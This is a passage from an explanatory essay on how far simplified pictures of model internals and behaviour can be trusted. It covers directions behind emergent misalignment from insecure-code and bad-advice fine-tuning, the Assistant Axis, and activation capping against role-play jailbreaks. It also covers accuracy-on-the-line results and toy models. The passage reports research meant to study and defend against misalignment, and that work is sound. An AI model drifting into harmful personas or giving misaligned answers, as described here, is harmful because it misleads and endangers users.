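Removing a direction found with one form of training data can fail to reduce misalignment in a model trained on another form. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%. A developer who relied on a picture drawn from one kind of data could therefore make a model trained on another kind more misaligned.

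Other work casts doubt on a universal direction. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found that different categories of refusal have different directions, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them.

Li and colleagues had more success with distance. They used the model's activations before training to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the centre of the harmful training data. The trained model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the centre. At the layer where the relationship was strongest, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This supports the idea that behaviour changes gradually with distance. But the correlation is for averages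 over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it would be weaker for individual prompts.

Distance predicted harmfulness poorly after small changes to a prompt. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harmfulness of the answers by dozens of points on a 100-point scale. In tests of such additions and of paraphrases, the correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. Distance treats all directions alike, so the researchers' next method differed in using regression to find the one direction that best predicted harmfulness on the 822 prompts. On the altered questions, position along this direction had correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 with harmfulness.

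### How far from the Assistant?

A chatbot normally plays a helpful assistant, but it can slip into other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures this slippage. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role. The direction in which these averages varied most ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The models' default character was near the consultant end.

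The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activation in the default character and the average across the roles. This direction was close to the direction of greatest variance in all three models, but they recommend using the difference for other models because the two directions may not always match.

The axis tracks some kinds of harm. Models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or explored whether AI is conscious. In another test, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role and then made a harmful request. The model's position on the axis during the role-play correlated with its rate of harmful answers (r = 0.39–0.52), accounting for about 15–27% of the variation.

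A single axis can't fully account for harmful answers, because models can move away from the assistant character in different directions. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon, so a second axis is needed to distinguish them. Models at the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, so the one-dimensional picture is better for identifying where a model is safe than for predicting what it will do elsewhere.

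To keep a model near the assistant end, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. If h is an activation, v the axis scaled to length 1 and τ the lowest position they allow, they replace h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

An activation above τ stays unchanged, and one 3 units below τ gets 3 units of v added. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and τ by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

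Restoring a model's position on the axis doesn't always restore its behaviour. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had drifted during long coding sessions. For example, a model that normally says it has no preferences might name a favourite programming language. In Qwen 3 32B, steering the activations back along the Assistant Axis moved them towards their normal position, but the answers became slightly less assistant-like. The researchers steered only one layer and measured the model's manner, not whether it did harm, so this doesn't contradict the jailbreak result.

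*Social Priors* (2026) reports a similar case in which all the fine-tuned models had moved away from the assistant end, but capping this movement didn't change how much they endorsed the claims under study. The movement and the change in endorsement can therefore occur together without one causing the other.

The Assistant Axis also overlaps with the shared directions behind emergent misalignment. Nadaf found an average cosine of 0.565 between those directions and the model's assistant direction. Removing only the part of the shared directions perpendicular to the assistant direction still prevented misalignment completely. A picture of that model with the Assistant Axis as its only axis would therefore leave out directions that were enough to control whether it became misaligned.

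### A line through thousands of models

Some useful pictures plot models instead of inputs. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, but for many shifts the points all lay close to one line.

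The researchers plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, because this makes the lines straighter. In one comparison, they took 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on a newer collection made in a similar way. A straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variance. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

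The line usually lies below the diagonal, so models do worse on the shifted data. Suppose the shift lowers every model's position by 0.5. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data then has 78% on shifted data, and one with 99% has 97%. A developer who knew the line could predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data, without knowing how the images had changed across thousands of dimensions.

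Language models show a similar tendency. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats it as expected, so it controls for accuracy on familiar data before checking whether success on one shifted test predicts success on another.

But Miller and colleagues found no such line for images of tissue from different hospitals, whose laboratories stain and photograph samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy on a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

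*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed how the line can even slope downwards. The paper's explanation is that if some training labels are wrong, a model that fits every label has to memorise the wrong ones using nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the right answer. This may do little harm on familiar data, where the effects of many nuisance features roughly cancel out. But a shift that moves these features systematically can make their effects add up.

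Suppose a model gives a set of inputs a score of 3, where a score above zero is correct, and each nuisance feature has a weight of 0.1. A shift moves each feature against its weight by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 such features, the average score falls to 2, and about 2% of the inputs become errors. With 1,000 features, the average falls to −7, and about 99% become errors. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the share of errors for linear classifiers. In this example, their bound implies that at least 91% of the inputs become errors.

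More training data can make this worse, because it contains more wrong labels to memorise. The researchers confirmed the effect with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images. They added random noise to the labels of half the images and made each region of the world misleadingly predictive of certain labels. Among networks that fitted every label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean, or when the networks didn't fit all the noisy labels. Such heavy noise is unusual, so the experiment shows that the reversal can happen in real networks, but not that it is common.

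The plot failed for the same reason as the drawing with axis a. The nuisance directions hardly affected the outcome on familiar inputs, so nobody could tell from accuracy on those inputs how much a model relied on these directions. The shift then moved the inputs along them.

### What can a toy picture establish?

Scientists often learn from toy models, which leave out almost everything. The philosophers Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann argue that toy models belonging to a well-confirmed theory can explain how something actually happens, while stand-alone ones explain only how it could happen.

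Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation is a toy model that isn't derived from a broader theory. Two groups live on a checkerboard, and people move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even when everyone would accept being in a local minority, the board usually ends up strongly segregated. This refutes the claim that segregation must come from a strong desire for it. Whether mild preferences explain segregation in a particular city can only be found out by studying that city.

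A drawing of two blobs along the line between their centres provably shows the right overlap for two Gaussians of the same shape, in any number of dimensions. When the blobs stand for two collections of text, the drawing shows only that a model could meet inputs that its training data rarely cover. The illustrator chooses the distance between the blobs, so that distance isn't evidence about how much the texts overlap. Researchers can measure the overlap instead, for example by testing how often a classifier confuses the two collections.

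Herd's error map shows how a model could pass every test on familiar inputs and still fail, even in a gap between its training examples. That is enough to refute the claim that passing those tests proves a model safe. But nobody measured the lakes on the map, so we can't use their sizes to estimate how often a model will fail, or how large a change to an ordinary input would cause a failure.

Some conclusions from a toy model depend on its number of dimensions. In the 1920s, the physicist Ernst Ising modelled a magnet as a row of atoms, each of which tends to align with its neighbours. He proved that the row can't stay magnetised above absolute zero, and wrongly concluded that the same was true in three dimensions. In a flat grid or a solid block, each atom has more neighbours, and the model does stay magnetised at low temperatures.

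Repeating the calculation with more dimensions can catch such mistakes. The rule that learning helps when κ cos θ exceeds 1/2 is the same for two coefficients and for two thousand. The belief that errors lie far from ordinary inputs does not hold in general, because in the linear example they are far away in two dimensions but relatively close in a thousand.

Researchers can't test an error map this way until they specify its axes. For forks, one axis could be the number of tines, and researchers could measure a network's errors while varying the number of tines, the material, the lighting and the angle. If the errors depended mainly on the number of tines, the map would be accurate for those changes. For honesty, they would first have to find an axis that predicts what the model does, and then check whether the axis still predicts it when the model is under pressure to lie.
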